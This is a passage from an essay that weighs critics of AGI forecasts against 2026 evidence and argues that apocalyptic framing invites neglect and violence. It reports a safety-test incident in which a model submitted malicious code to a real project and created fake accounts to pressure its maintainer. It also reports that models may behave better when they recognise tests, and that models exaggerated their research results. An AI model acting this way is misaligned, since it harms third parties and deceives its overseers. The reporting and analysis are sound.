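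Some people have warned about AI against their own interests. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. These choices don't prove either man right, but they are hard to explain if the fear is only marketing.

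Lindsay also objects that stories about AGI contradict themselves. Anything follows logically from a contradiction, and he thinks this is why the stories can promise both order and chaos. His main example is a book by Henry Kissinger and three coauthors, who expect either a race that humanity loses control of or the supremacy of one victor. But expecting one of two outcomes isn't a contradiction. A doctor who says that an untreated patient will either recover or die hasn't made a logical mistake, though a more precise forecast would be more useful.

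### What 2026 changed

In November 2025, Lindsay put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". He defined AGI strictly, as one system that exceeds human abilities in every area, and no public system does that yet. But he supported the estimate by comparing AI with machines that beat people at particular tasks, such as chess and Go. The comparison doesn't fit general-purpose models that do both professional programming and new mathematics. An estimate of nearly zero through 2041 is no longer reasonable.

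Lindsay also claims that language models are "bullshit machines", which produce persuasive text with no concern for truth. They still produce plenty of bad arguments, but if a computer has checked every step of a mathematical proof, the proof is correct whether or not the system that wrote it had any concern for truth. According to Geraci, almost all the engineers and scholars who wrote about the Singularity for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 thought a computer equal to the human brain was centuries away at the earliest. AI may not have reached that point, but "centuries" now looks badly wrong. Belsunces Gonçalves's claim that nobody can check the promises also looks weaker now, at least for promises about mathematics and programming.

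The danger is harder to measure than the ability, but there is some direct evidence of it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, described one case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In a July cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. The institute reports that the attack did no harm.

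When researchers then replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though its answers to separate questions often described such an attack as harmful. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also more often mentioned being tested, so their better behavior may partly reflect an ability to recognize tests.

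Lindsay quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that "computers don't give a damn" as a reason to doubt AGI. The incident suggests that a system can do damage without caring. Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on the AI caring about anything human, and here a model could describe the harm correctly and still cause it. The incident supports the premise that nobody yet knows how to align such systems reliably. But an attack on one software project is very far from human extinction, and it does not support the premise that failure will kill everyone.

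Forecasters have become more worried. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), members of the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Christiano, who had rejected Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia.

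These are judgments, and some come from the people critics accuse of prophecy. Other evidence suggests slower progress. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that the better model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, the other achieved 2 percent, and both exaggerated their results. A sceptic can reasonably cite this as evidence against an intelligence explosion in 2027, but it doesn't support dismissing one altogether.

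Some of the critics' other points are as strong as when they were made. Nobody has uploaded a human mind, so Moravec's heaven is about as speculative as it was in 1988. Lindsay worries about generals who trust AI too much and about a financial crash if investors lose faith in it, and Thelot asks who would share in the wealth. None of these concerns depends on whether AGI is near.

### Harm from a story that may be true

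A sound argument can still do harm if people hear it as the story of a last battle. For example, they may neglect anything that comes after the expected end. In a 2013 study of American opinion, the political scientists David Barker and David Bearce found that believers in the Second Coming were less likely to support government action on climate change. Someone who expects AI either to kill everyone or to solve everything by 2030 has a similar reason to ignore pensions and sea walls. Ignoring them is sensible if the forecast is right, but most people who hold it should be uncertain enough to keep maintaining both.

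The story also makes warnings easy to dismiss. Thelot's essay, for example, argues for discounting them because of how they sound. Attaching a date makes this worse. If 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, many people will remember the title *AI 2027* and forget that its writers were uncertain about the year. If the danger then arrives in 2032, fewer people may be listening to warnings about it.

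Violence is the gravest possibility. Early on April 10, 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, who allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters within the hour and threatened to burn it down. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that, according to court documents, he had written about the risk from AI and "our impending extinction". Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that authorities believe he traveled to the city intending to kill Altman.

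The attack injured nobody. Prosecutors charged the man with attempted murder and attempted arson, among other crimes (Bloomberg, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026). His public defender called the case "a property crime at best". His lawyers said he had been having an acute mental health crisis (Bloomberg, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). On July 8 a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). At that point no court had decided whether he carried out the attack, or why.

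If the allegations are true, fear of AI was at least part of his thinking. One case can't show how often such fear leads to violence, and many people worry about AI without attacking anybody. The case also doesn't show that he imagined a last battle. "Our impending extinction" describes a danger, and a person could come to believe in it through an argument, a story or an illness.

The argument for AI risk does not support killing an executive, even for someone who ignores the moral objection. One of its premises is that more and more groups will be able to build dangerous AI, and OpenAI already has several close competitors. Killing its chief executive would not stop them, and would probably make governments less willing to listen to anyone who shared the killer's fears. The attack would make sense only if the danger came from one person and would end with that person's defeat, as it does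 with the dragon in Revelation. Writers on AI can avoid encouraging this mistake by describing the danger as a technology that many people are building.
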